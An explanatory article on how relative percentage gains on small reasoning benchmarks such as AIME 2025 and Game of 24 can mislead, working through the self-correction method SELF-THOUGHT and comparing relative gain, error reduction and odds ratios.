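# Percentage gains on small reasoning benchmarks: variance, ceiling effects and what a large improvement shows

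## Percentage gains, small tests and self-correction

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Researchers use benchmarks to find out whether a new method improves a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They test the model with and without the method, count the right answers, and often publish the difference as a percentage. Some very large percentages come from work on self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 82, 126 and 200 percent for one model on three reasoning tests, the last of which has only 30 problems.

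### Scores and gains

An item is one problem in a benchmark, and a run is one complete pass of a model over all the items. Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right in a run. The baseline is the score that researchers compare a method's score against. In self-correction work, it is usually the accuracy of the model's first answers, before any revision.

Suppose a model gets 3 of 30 items right at first and 6 of 30 after revision. Its accuracy rises from 10% to 20%, a difference of 10 percentage points. The relative gain is that difference divided by the baseline, (20 − 10) / 10, or 100%. Both figures describe the same three extra right answers, and an author may report either one. A relative gain of 200% means the final score is three times the baseline, whether right answers rise from 2 to 6 or from 200 to 600.

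### Why the same model gives different answers

A model run twice on the same 30 items will often get a different number right, because its text is generated by random sampling. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text.

The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1 have about 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Another setting, top_p, limits the draw to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.95.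 The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so a new seed means new draws.

Small differences early in an answer matter because the model builds the rest on them. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, work through an arithmetic puzzle step by step. About 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step, or roughly three words, such as "4 + 9".

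Researchers also differ in the settings they use. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tabulated how developers tested 21 openly available models on one mathematics exam. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, and attempts per problem from 1 to 64. The group also found that scores on small tests vary a good deal from one seed to the next. A published accuracy from a single run is one sample from the many scores the model could have produced. A revised answer is also newly sampled, whether or not the revision corrects an error.

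### The tests

The test that comes up most often here is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in the United States. The Mathematical Association of America invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and at least the top 5% on the AMC 12, two of its easier contests. The AIME has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. There are two versions each year, one for the main date and one for students who cannot attend it. A student may take only one, but AI researchers combine them into a set of 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

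AMC 2023 is a somewhat easier test from the same family. The common version has 40 items from the two AMC 12 papers of 2023, according to *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), so each item is worth 2.5 points. The original contest is multiple-choice. For Hugging Face's *AIMO Validation AMC*, a collection of 83 problems from the 2022 and 2023 contests, the makers rewrote the problems to have integer answers and discarded those they could not rewrite. In one problem, a frog makes random jumps along the number line, and the contestant must find the probability that it ever lands on 10. The answer is 1/2. In the rewritten version, the model must express this probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n, so the correct answer is 3.

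In Game of 24, the player gets four numbers and must combine them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Yao and colleagues took 1,362 games from a website that ranks them by how long people need to solve them, and kept games 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard. A game can have several solutions, so the scorer checks that the equation is valid, equals 24 and uses each number exactly once. In 2023 GPT-4 solved 4% of these games when it worked step by step.

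In Word Sorting, the model gets a list of words and must put them in order, usually alphabetical. *VerifyBench* (2025) reprints an item with 19 words and a reply that puts 17 of them in order but leaves out "cortex" and "foot". The reply counts as wrong. The Word Sorting scores that Wan and colleagues published differ by multiples of 1.25 points, as they would on a set of 80 lists.

In Wordle, a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. After each guess, green marks a letter in the right place, yellow a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word, and gray a letter that the word does not contain (*AGI Is Coming... Right After AI Learns to Play Wordle*, 2025). In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had models play 200 games. The score for each game falls in equal steps from 1 for a correct first guess to 0 for failing all six. The result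 is therefore an average score rather than an accuracy, but one can still calculate a relative gain from it.

Researchers like these tests partly because they are hard. If a model already gets nearly everything right, a new method has little room to show an improvement, as has happened with older tests. *AMO-Bench* (2025) noted that some mathematics competitions had become less of a challenge for the best models, and offered 50 harder problems in their place. Very hard problems are scarce, so the hardest tests also tend to be tiny. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives results for AIME 2026 and for a test of 12 problems that the leading models of the time had failed to solve. Annual contests also provide new questions every year, which helps because a model's training data may include old problems and their solutions. *USA* (2026) mentions recency as a reason for using AIME 2025.

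Small tests are also cheaper to run. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 school mathematics problems, but tested most of its models on a sample of 200 questions to save money. A 30-item test costs far less still, which matters when a method calls the model several times per item.

AIME answers are integers, which a program can compare without any judgement, and a blind guess has one chance in a thousand of being right. Answers from other contests can be harder to score. *USA* also uses a set of 33 problems whose answers include fractions and square roots, so the scorer must decide whether two expressions that look different are mathematically equal. Even with integers, the program has to find the answer in the model's text, and an answer it cannot find normally counts as wrong.

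### How self-correction works

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines self-correction as using language models to refine a language model's response at the time of answering, possibly with outside tools or knowledge. It often has three stages. In the game with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might first answer (13 − 9) × 10 − 4. A second prompt contains the puzzle, this answer and an instruction to look for mistakes, and the model writes a critique saying that the expression uses each number once but comes to 36 instead of 24. A third prompt adds the critique, and the model answers again, perhaps with (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The model may also find nothing wrong and keep its answer, or find a fault that does not exist.

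*Self-Refine* (2023) is an early form of this loop. One model writes the answer, the critique and the revision, with no additional training, and repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. Huang and colleagues used three model calls for one round of correction and five for two rounds, compared with one call for the first answer alone. In shorter versions, the model revises its first answer without writing a critique. Wan and colleagues replaced the critique with a step in which the model writes out the problem's variables and constraints in general form before trying again.

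The results of self-correction depend heavily on what information goes into the critique. Huang and colleagues introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for cases where the model relies only on its own abilities. One of their prompts, "Review your previous answer and determine whether it's correct," gives no hint about whether the answer was right. Outside feedback can come from a program that runs the model's code, a search engine, a person or the answer key, which gives the most help.

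In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested self-correction in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with and without the answer key. On GSM8K, 75.9% of its first answers were correct. Accuracy rose to 84.3% when the researchers used the key to stop revision as soon as an answer was correct, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds of revision without the key. Because the key prevents correct answers from being changed, revision cannot lower accuracy, but a user who had the key would not need the model.

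In Wordle, Stav and colleagues count the model's revisions as intrinsic because it reconsiders each guess before playing it, without seeing any new tiles. The coloured tiles do come from outside the model, but they are part of the puzzle, and the model gets them with or without self-correction.

### Four outcomes for an item

After one round of correction, every item has one of four histories. A right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong answer can stay wrong or become right. The usual shorthand for the two changes is damage and repair. Stav and colleagues published all four shares for DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, on 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Converted into numbers of questions, they are:

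| Outcome | First answer | Revised answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right | right | right | 10 |
| Damaged | right | wrong | 17 |
| Repaired | wrong | right | 30 |
| Stays wrong | wrong | wrong | 143 |

The model began with 27 correct answers, lost 17 of them and gained 30, and ended with 40. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20%, a relative gain of 48%.

The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, here 30 of 173, or 17%. The damage rate, d, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong, here 17 of 27, or 63%. If a is the baseline accuracy, the accuracy after revision is a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × r. In this trial, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose by almost half despite the high damage rate, because it started with far more wrong answers than right ones.

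Neither Stav and colleagues nor Wan and colleagues report these rates. Both give repairs and damage as shares of all items, which are 15% and 8.5% in this example. A reader who sees 8.5% could easily think the model revises carefully.

### The question

Researchers have reached different conclusions about intrinsic self-correction. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that it mostly made reasoning worse. A year later, Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the literature and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produces successful self-correction in general tasks, though they allowed for exceptions in tasks unusually well suited to it. In 2026, Stav and colleagues tested newer models and reported significant gains on all their benchmarks when they pooled the results of five models.

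A reported gain of 200% on a 30-item test like AIME may mean four more right answers, an increase from 2 to 6. The revision step may have found real mistakes in four solutions. But a second attempt with no critique may have done as well, the first run may have been unlucky, or the scorer may have parsed the revised answers and not the originals. Even if the method did repair those four solutions, the result doesn't show that it would do the same on the next thirty problems.

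## A published case: gains of 82, 126 and 200 percent

*Beyond Output Critique* reports relative gains of 126.30% on Game of 24, 81.82% on Word Sorting and 199.85% on AIME 2025 for GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in 2024. Wan and colleagues got these gains with a self-correction method they call SELF-THOUGHT. Their headline leaves out two of the five tests they ran, AIME 2024, where the model gained 50%, and CheckmateInOne, where it gained 9%. In CheckmateInOne, the model reads the moves of a chess game so far and must name the move that gives checkmate.

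### How SELF-THOUGHT works

The model first answers the problem in the ordinary way. Wan and colleagues then prompt it to distil the problem without solving it. The model writes down the key values, the goal and the constraints, a more general version of the problem, a restatement as a Python programming task with named inputs, and sometimes the form of the answer. For the Game of 24 puzzle 4, 8, 11, 13, GPT-4o-mini listed the four numbers, the permitted operations, the rule that each number appears once, and the target of 24. Another prompt combines this summary, which the researchers call a task abstraction, with the original problem, and the model solves it. Each round adds two model calls. The researchers ran up to five rounds, but the headline figures come from a single round.

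One of the paper's examples is an AIME 2024 problem about a lottery. Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and the lottery draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of hers come up and the grand prize if all four do. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize. GPT-4o-mini first counted 6 ways to match two numbers, 4 ways to match three and 1 way to match four, and arrived at 1/11. This left out the choices for the other numbers drawn. After the abstraction step, it multiplied the 6 by the 15 possible pairs of other numbers and the 4 by the 6 possible single numbers. This gave 90 + 24 + 1 = 115 ways to win a prize and the correct probability of 1/115.

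This is a real repair of a mathematical mistake, though the model never searched for it. Wan and colleagues describe the abstraction as drawn from the problem and the first answer, but the prompts in their appendix have slots only for the problem and the distilled information. Their software may also pass on the earlier conversation. Otherwise, the model has no access to its first answer and solves the problem again with better information, so "repaired" means that the first attempt failed and the second succeeded.

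### From percentages to right answers

A reader can convert the published scores back into counts of right answers. On a small test of n items, each right answer adds 100/n points, so every score is a whole multiple of 100/n.

On Game of 24, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 38.78% to 87.76%. Wan and colleagues say they used 99 puzzles, but 38.78% of 99 is 38.4, which is not a whole number of puzzles. The two scores match 38 and 86 correct out of 98, or 19 and 43 out of 49. Another score in the tables, 11.22%, is 11 out of 98 but 5.5 out of 49, so the test probably had 98 puzzles.

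The chess test has a larger discrepancy. Its stated size is 3,500 positions, which would allow scores in steps of 0.03 points, but every chess score in the tables is a multiple of 1.33 points, the step for a test of 75 positions. The 3,500 is presumably the size of the collection from which the researchers drew their sample. The same method gives 80 lists for Word Sorting and confirms that each AIME has 30 problems.

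With the published repairs and damage, a reader can rebuild the whole first round for GPT-4o-mini:

| Test | Items | Right at first | Repaired | Damaged | Right after one round | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 98 | 38 | 50 | 2 | 86 | 126% |
| Word Sorting | 80 | 44 | 36 | 0 | 80 | 82% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 200% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 50% |
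| CheckmateInOne | 75 | 23 | 11 | 9 | 25 | 9% |

The decimals in the headline figures carry no information. Going from 2 to 6 right answers is a gain of exactly 200%, and the 199.85% comes from dividing the rounded difference between the scores, 13.33 points, by the rounded starting score, 6.67. The headline gain on Game of 24 appears in the results section as 48.98%, less than half the headline figure, because the results section gives the difference between the two scores in percentage points but writes it with a percent sign.

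Over all five tests, GPT-4o-mini went from 113 to 206 right answers out of 313, and 84 of the 93 extra ones came from Game of 24 and Word Sorting. On the other three tests, two AIME papers and a set of chess positions, it went from 31 to 40 out of 135. There it solved 20 items it had missed at first and missed 11 it had solved. Nine of those 11 were chess positions, 39% of the 23 it had solved at first.

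Wan and colleagues also ran Self-Refine, a loop of critique and revision from 2023, on the same first answers to AIME 2025. It took GPT-4o-mini from 2 to 5 correct answers out of 30 in one round, a relative gain of 150%. Their own method, whose 200% gain on this test is the largest in the headline, solved one more problem than Self-Refine.

Results from other models support the method more consistently. Wan and colleagues tested six models on both AIME papers: GPT-4o-mini, the larger GPT-4o, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and two open models from 2024, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. One round of SELF-THOUGHT raised the score in nine of the twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the other three. Total correct answers rose from 124 to 151 out of 360, a relative gain of 22%. This is much less than 200%, but it is based on twelve comparisons instead of one.

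A model's score can stay the same even when the set of problems it solves changes. Qwen-2.5-7B got 3 of 30 problems right on AIME 2025 both before and after SELF-THOUGHT, but it lost all three of its original correct answers and gained three others.

The tables have no error bars, and the spacing of the scores suggests a single run. Averaging three runs of an AIME exam would produce scores such as 21.11%, and none appear. The later rounds give some idea of how much the scores can vary. On Game of 24, GPT-4o-mini solved 86, 86, 92, 83 and 82 puzzles after rounds one to five. The total was the same after the first two rounds, but 12 puzzles had gone from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. The reported gain would have been 142% if the experiment had stopped after round three, and 116% if it had stopped after round five.

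### The authors' own controls

Wan and colleagues report more checks than many papers of this kind. They publish repairs and damage separately, which is useful because the final chess scores alone would not show how many answers changed in each direction. They also ran four earlier methods of intrinsic self-correction on the same items. With GPT-4o-mini on Game of 24, Self-Refine lowered the score from 38 puzzles to 25, so a second prompt alone does not explain SELF-THOUGHT's score of 86.

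They also compared SELF-THOUGHT with self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same question and takes the most common one. This tests whether the extra calls alone explain the gain. For o3-mini, they reported that SELF-THOUGHT matched or beat self-consistency with 3 and 5 samples. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a five-round variant of SELF-THOUGHT scored more than 20 points higher than self-consistency on Game of 24.

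This comparison favours the new method in two ways. The researchers matched the number of samples to the number of correction rounds, but each round takes two calls, so five rounds plus the first answer take 11 calls, while the vote takes 5. Majority voting is also poorly suited to Game of 24. Yao and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that choosing the most frequent answer works only when there are few possible answers. Two correct answers to the same puzzle may be different expressions, which splits the vote. AIME answers are integers, so voting is a fair baseline there.

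Wan and colleagues ran ablations, replacing one part of the method to test whether the abstraction itself produces the gain. In one variant the model applies the abstraction prompt and answers in a single step. In another it first extracts a plain list of inputs and constraints, and in a third it summarises the problem in its own words before solving it. The summary variant uses about as many calls as SELF-THOUGHT but performs poorly, so they conclude that several steps of prompting cannot explain the gain.

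That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because the variants are weak baselines. GPT-4o-mini had 38 Game of 24 puzzles correct before any revision, and the variants left it with 11, 22 and 26. The summary variant turned 22 of the 38 correct answers into wrong ones. A prompt that does this has some fault of its own, so beating it is weak evidence of why SELF-THOUGHT succeeds. None of the variants simply repeats the original question. With o3-mini, which already solved 85 of the 98 puzzles, the single-step variant did better than SELF-THOUGHT, with 97 correct after five rounds compared with 93.

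Counting items also reveals an error in the ablation tables. The single-step variant's scores on Word Sorting are 58.33%, 50% and 91.67%, all multiples of one twelfth, while every other Word Sorting score is a multiple of one eightieth. According to the published figures, the variant's first round corrected as many answers as it spoiled, so GPT-4o-mini's score should have stayed at 55%, but the table gives 58.33%. The researchers seem to have scored this variant on 12 lists, or a small multiple of 12, instead of the full 80. The comparison on that test is best ignored.

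### DISTIL-THOUGHT: a template from another model

Small models often write poor abstractions, so Wan and colleagues designed DISTIL-THOUGHT, which also gives the small model an abstraction that GPT-4o-mini wrote for another problem of the same kind. They use one abstraction per task as a template for every item in that task.

Some of the individual gains are larger than the headline figures. Llama-3.3-70B went from 19 to 98 of 98 on Game of 24, from 60 to 80 of 80 on Word Sorting and from 6 to 29 of 75 on the chess positions. On AIME 2025 it went from 1 to 7 of 30, a relative gain of 600%. It finished ahead of GPT-4o-mini, whose template it was using, on Game of 24 and the chess positions. The much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B improved from 8 to 41 on Game of 24, but only from 6 to 7 on AIME 2024 and from 3 to 4 on AIME 2025. On Word Sorting it did worse with the template (39 lists) than with its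 own abstractions (53).

The choice of template is the weak point of the design. The researchers picked it at random from the cases in which GPT-4o-mini had successfully corrected its first answer. Identifying those cases requires knowing the right answers, so DISTIL-THOUGHT relies on the answer key, once per task rather than once per problem, as well as on a second model. It is therefore not intrinsic self-correction as Huang and colleagues define it, and its gains are not directly comparable with those of methods that used neither an answer key nor a second model.

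Wan and colleagues describe no separate set of problems for making templates, so they seem to have used GPT-4o-mini's successful corrections on the benchmarks themselves. On AIME 2025 there were only four of these after one round. The direct leak would be small, since a template made from one problem can give away at most that problem, but even one matters on a test where Llama gained six right answers. On Game of 24 one puzzle in 98 is negligible, but the template may pass on something more general, such as the form of expression that the scorer accepts. Making the template from an earlier contest, such as AIME 2023, and keeping the 2025 paper for testing would remove the doubt with little extra work. They mention choosing the case at random as a limitation, but their concern is that a better template may exist.

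### Two earlier jumps on Game of 24

Large gains on Game of 24 were reported before SELF-THOUGHT. In the best-known case, Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023) raised GPT-4's success rate from 4% to 74% on 100 puzzles, a relative gain of 1,750%.

Combining four numbers takes three operations, so the researchers divided the work into three steps. At each step the model proposes possible operations and the numbers they leave over. From 4, 9, 10 and 13 it might compute 13 − 9 = 4 and be left with 4, 4 and 10. It then rates each set of remaining numbers three times as sure, maybe or impossible, according to whether the set can still reach 24. The software keeps the five best sets at each step. When it kept only the best one, GPT-4 solved 45% of the puzzles.

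The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. The 4% is the average success rate of a single attempt in which GPT-4 writes out its intermediate equations. When GPT-4 had 100 attempts at each puzzle, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right, it solved 49%. The gain over that score is 51%. A simple self-correction method, in which GPT-4 reflected on its mistakes for up to ten rounds and got a signal from the scorer whenever its answer was wrong, reached 27%.

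The same paper also contains evidence that the large gain was specific to Game of 24. It tests a general version of Tree of Thoughts, in which the model drafts five strategies, votes for the best, writes five solutions and votes again. With this version, GPT-4 rose from 86% to 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 had less room to improve on those tests, but the search that worked so well on Game of 24 was designed around that puzzle's rules. It also needed a strong model to propose and judge the steps, since GPT-3.5 rose only from 3% to 19% on the puzzle.

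The 74% result may not hold up in other tests. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites a later test in which GPT-4 with Tree of Thoughts solved 41% of 100 randomly chosen puzzles. This is not a failed replication, because the puzzles were different and the implementation may have been too. But Yao and colleagues had deliberately chosen relatively hard games, so a random sample should have been easier.

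Two years later, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) reported an even larger jump in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*. GPT-4o solved 10 of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt and 99 with their method, which lets a model keep notes from one problem to the next. Before each puzzle, the software retrieves the three most similar earlier puzzles and the model's own answers to them. The model uses these to revise its notes, then solves the new puzzle. It has no answer key, so it must judge for itself which of its earlier ideas were good.

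Early in the sequence, GPT-4o wrote a short Python program that tries every combination of the four numbers, saved it in its notes, and used more or less the same code from then on. There are 6 ways to choose two of the four numbers, and each pair can give 6 results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are 36 possible first moves. There are then 18 possible second moves and 6 possible third moves, which makes at most 3,888 sequences. A computer can check them all in a fraction of a second.

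Suzgun and colleagues ran a control with the same instructions, including those for writing and running Python, but with the notes left empty. GPT-4o then solved 19 puzzles. So 9 of its 89 extra right answers came with the longer instructions, and the other 80 came once it could reuse what it had found. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, could also keep notes, but it only went from 12 puzzles to 14. It never settled on a program and kept calculating by hand.

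### One procedure or many repairs?

The contrast between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that GPT-4o's jump from 10 to 99 came from finding one program that solves all the puzzles. The 100 puzzles are therefore not 100 independent pieces of evidence about the method, because a model that finds the program gets nearly every puzzle right, and otherwise it barely improves. The result is genuine, and it is excellent for someone who needs Game of 24 solved. But the percentage gain reflects how badly GPT-4o played without the program as much as what the notes added, and it predicts little about tasks that have no such program.

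AIME has no universal procedure for solving its problems, and Suzgun and colleagues still saw a large gain there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 23% to 50% on AIME 2024, or from 7 problems to 15, which they attribute to algebraic and combinatorial insights in its notes. So a universal procedure cannot fully explain gains of this size. Suzgun and colleagues add that smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini saw limited benefit, because they solved too few problems to fill their notes with useful material.

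SELF-THOUGHT could produce the same kind of switch. Its abstraction prompt includes an instruction to recast the problem as a Python task, and its large gains came on the two tests where one routine can solve every item. GPT-4o-mini corrected all 36 lists it had sorted wrongly and kept the others correct. Llama-3.3-70B, with its template, solved every Game of 24 puzzle, including the 79 it had failed at first. These results look more like a single change that applies to every item than dozens of separate corrections. That change is not necessarily a better solving method, because some of the first answers in Game of 24 contained nothing the scorer could accept.

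The published transcripts don't show a program at work, though. Given 2, 3, 4 and 7, GPT-4o-mini wrote its abstraction and then tried about ten combinations by hand, none of which made 24. It then answered 4 × 7 − 3 × 2 = 24, although it had already worked out that this expression equals 22. It found a correct expression only in the second round. This puzzle was one of the 12 it still had wrong after the first round, so the transcripts for the puzzles it had solved by then may look different.

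Qwen-2.5-7B's results on Word Sorting are harder to explain by a reliable routine, because the gain did not last. With SELF-THOUGHT, the model went from 11 correctly sorted lists to 53 in one round, a relative gain of 382%. Over the next four rounds it fell to 49, 43, 36 and 28.

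## Arithmetic: how the starting score sets the size of a percentage gain

Qwen-2.5-7B could gain 382% on Word Sorting because it started with only 11 of the 80 lists in order and finished with 53. GPT-4o started with 69, so its perfect score after one round of SELF-THOUGHT was a relative gain of only 16%. Qwen's percentage is 24 times as large, although it finished with fewer correct lists. Relative gain divides the improvement by the starting score, so a lower start allows a larger percentage whatever the method.

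### The largest gain a baseline allows

If p is the baseline accuracy, the largest possible relative gain is (1 − p) / p, or the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, because the final score cannot exceed 100%. GPT-4o-mini started AIME 2025 with 2 right and 28 wrong, so it could gain at most 1,400%. The reasoning model o3-mini started the same test with 22 right and 8 wrong, so its limit was 36%. DeepSeek-R1 started Word Sorting at 97.5%, where the limit is 2.6%, and reached it by correctly sorting the two lists it had missed.

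The formula also gives the highest baseline from which a given gain is possible. A gain of 100% needs a baseline of 50% or less, so no method can double the score of a model that already gets 60% of the items right. A gain of 200% needs a baseline of 33.3% or less.

When the starting score is low, each extra problem adds much more to the percentage gain. Two extra AIME problems are a 100% gain for a model that starts with 2, but a 9% gain for o3-mini, which went from 22 to 24. If GPT-4o-mini had started with 1 right answer instead of 2 and still finished with 6, its gain would have been 500%. If it had started with 3, the gain would have been 100%. Going from 0 to 6 is a larger improvement than going from 2 to 6, but its percentage gain is undefined because the baseline is zero.

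Newer models show the same effect on harder tests. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove 56 false mathematical statements, to see whether they would claim a proof, and then let them critique and revise their attempts up to twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 13.8% to 34.8% and Step 3.5 Flash from 7.1% to 27.8%. They gained almost the same number of points, 21.0 and 20.7, but their relative gains were 152% and 292%.

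### Equal skill at revising, unequal percentages

The repair rate r and the damage rate d explain why weak models show the large percentages. Dividing the change in accuracy, (1 − a) × r − a × d, by the baseline accuracy a gives

relative gain = r × (1 − a) / a − d

The formula multiplies the repair rate by the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. On AIME 2025, that ratio was 14 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for o3-mini. A method that repairs one in seven wrong answers and spoils no right ones would therefore raise GPT-4o-mini's score by 200%, the gain observed, and o3-mini's by 5%.

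On Humanity's Last Exam, Stav and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 16% of its wrong answers and damaged 27% of its right ones. DeepSeek V3.1 had a similar repair rate (17%) and a far higher damage rate (63%), yet its relative gain was 48%, while Gemini's was under 4%, from 55 right answers to 57 out of 161. DeepSeek gained more because it started from a lower score, 13.5% against Gemini's 34%.

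Revision raises a score only if r, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is greater than d × a / (1 − a), where d is the share of right answers it makes wrong and a is the starting accuracy. DeepSeek started at 13.5%, so it needed to correct only about 10% of its wrong answers to make up for changing 63% of its right ones to wrong ones. A model that started at 50% and revised at DeepSeek's rates would fall to 27%. At a starting accuracy of 90%, r must be nine times d to keep the score the same.

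### Error reduction and the odds ratio

Error reduction divides the same difference by the initial number of errors instead of the initial number of right answers. If p is the starting accuracy and q is the final accuracy, error reduction is (q − p) / (1 − p). On AIME 2025, GPT-4o-mini's four extra right answers removed 14% of its 28 errors, and o3-mini's two removed 25% of its 8. When a method turns no right answers wrong, error reduction equals the repair rate.

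The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and the odds ratio is the odds after revision divided by the odds before. An odds ratio of 1 means no change. GPT-4o-mini's odds went from 2/28 to 6/24, an odds ratio of 3.5. Counting wrong answers instead of right ones simply inverts the odds ratio, but it changes the relative gain from a 200% increase to a 14% decrease.

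Three results that Wan and colleagues obtained with one round of SELF-THOUGHT show how far the measures can diverge:

| Model and test | Before | After | Points | Relative gain | Error reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AIME 2025 | 2 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 13.3 | 200% | 14% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, CheckmateInOne | 31 of 75 | 49 of 75 | 24.0 | 58% | 41% | 2.7 |
| o3-mini, Word Sorting | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 | 7.5 | 8% | 75% | 4.3 |

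The three results rank differently in each column. GPT-4o's chess result has the largest gain in percentage points but the smallest odds ratio. GPT-4o-mini's AIME result has the largest relative gain and the smallest error reduction, while o3-mini's Word Sorting result has the smallest relative gain and the largest error reduction.

The disagreement comes entirely from the different baselines. If two methods revise the same first answers to the same items, the one with the higher final score is ahead on all four measures. The choice of measure matters when someone compares results across models, tests or papers.

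Item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, provides a theoretical reason to prefer the odds ratio for such comparisons. Dekoninck and colleagues use it to estimate how models would do on questions they have not attempted. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is eˣ / (1 + eˣ), where x is the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Suppose a method raises a model's ability by one unit. On a question where x was −3, the chance of success rises from 4.7% to 11.9%, a relative gain of 151%. Where x was 0, it rises from 50% to 73%, a gain of 46%, and where x was 3, from 95.3% to 98.2%, a gain of 3%. The odds ratio is 2.7 in all three cases. MathArena's version also lets questions differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, but dropping this feature left the ranking of models almost unchanged.

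When a test mixes easy and hard items, the odds ratio for the whole test can be smaller than the odds ratio on each item. If a model has a 10% chance of answering half the items correctly and a 90% chance on the rest, tripling the odds on every item raises those chances to 25% and 96.4%. Overall accuracy rises from 50% to 60.7%, which is an odds ratio of only 1.5. Two tests with different mixtures of items can therefore give different odds ratios for the same improvement. The odds ratio also has no finite value when a model's final score is 100%, as GPT-4o-mini's was on Word Sorting.

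Error reduction becomes unstable near 100%, just as relative gain does near zero. Stav and colleagues report that revision removed an average of 65.66% of the errors on SAT, a set of puzzles in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Mistral Large gained 30 points and removed 46% of its errors, while Gemini 3 Pro gained 3 points, from 97% to 100%, and removed all of them. The average error reduction calculated from the five models' printed scores is 68.5%, but it would be about 65.7% if Gemini had left one of its roughly seven errors uncorrected.

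### Averages of percentages

Stav and colleagues also report that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model from Google, improved by an average of 47.27% across seven tests. The figure is the plain average of seven relative gains:

| Test | First answer | Revised answer | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 60.68% | 82.91% | 36.6% |
| Hard reasoning tasks, open-ended | 38.20% | 43.40% | 13.6% |
| Hard reasoning tasks, multiple choice | 42.00% | 47.75% | 13.7% |
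| Humanity's Last Exam | 16.50% | 23.50% | 42.4% |
| Wordle | 0.088 | 0.275 | 212.5% |
| Hangman | 46.67 | 48.75 | 4.5% |
| Codenames | 1.198 | 1.289 | 7.6% |

Wordle alone accounts for 30 of the 47 points in the average gain. The other six tests average about 20%, and the median of all seven is 14%. The Wordle improvement is large and statistically significant, but because it outweighs the other six combined, the average is of little use for predicting the gain on an eighth test.

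The 212.5% also depends on the scoring scale, which runs from 1 down to 0. If the same results are expressed as an average number of guesses, with a failed game counted as seven, revision lowered the average from 6.5 to 5.4, an improvement of 17%.

Percentage gains are also hard to interpret in Codenames, a word-association game. The model gets a point for each target word and loses a point for each wrong pick, so scores can be negative and a score of zero has no special meaning. If every game began with one bonus point, the 7.6% gain would shrink to 4.1%, even though the model had played exactly as well. A percentage gain makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as a count of right answers.

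Low baselines can also distort an average downwards. Mistral Large's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 after revision. Over 200 games, that is a drop from 3.6 points to 0.6 out of a possible 200, but it counts as a loss of 83%. Including Wordle lowers Mistral's average gain from 29% over the other six tests to 13% over all seven.

An author can avoid these effects by averaging the scores first and then calculating one relative gain, which gives a ratio of means instead of a mean of ratios. Wan and colleagues did this for DISTIL-THOUGHT, the version of their method that uses a template from a larger model, and reported average improvements of 154.54% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 121.42% for Llama-3.3-70B. They calculated those figures from means rounded to whole numbers, such as 11% and 28% for Qwen. The unrounded means give 153% and 122%. A third option is to add up the correct answers from all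 the tests, which gives larger tests more weight.

| Model | Mean of the five relative gains | Gain in mean accuracy | Gain in total right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 203% | 153% | 230% (30 to 99 of 313) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 294% | 122% | 138% (96 to 228 of 313) |

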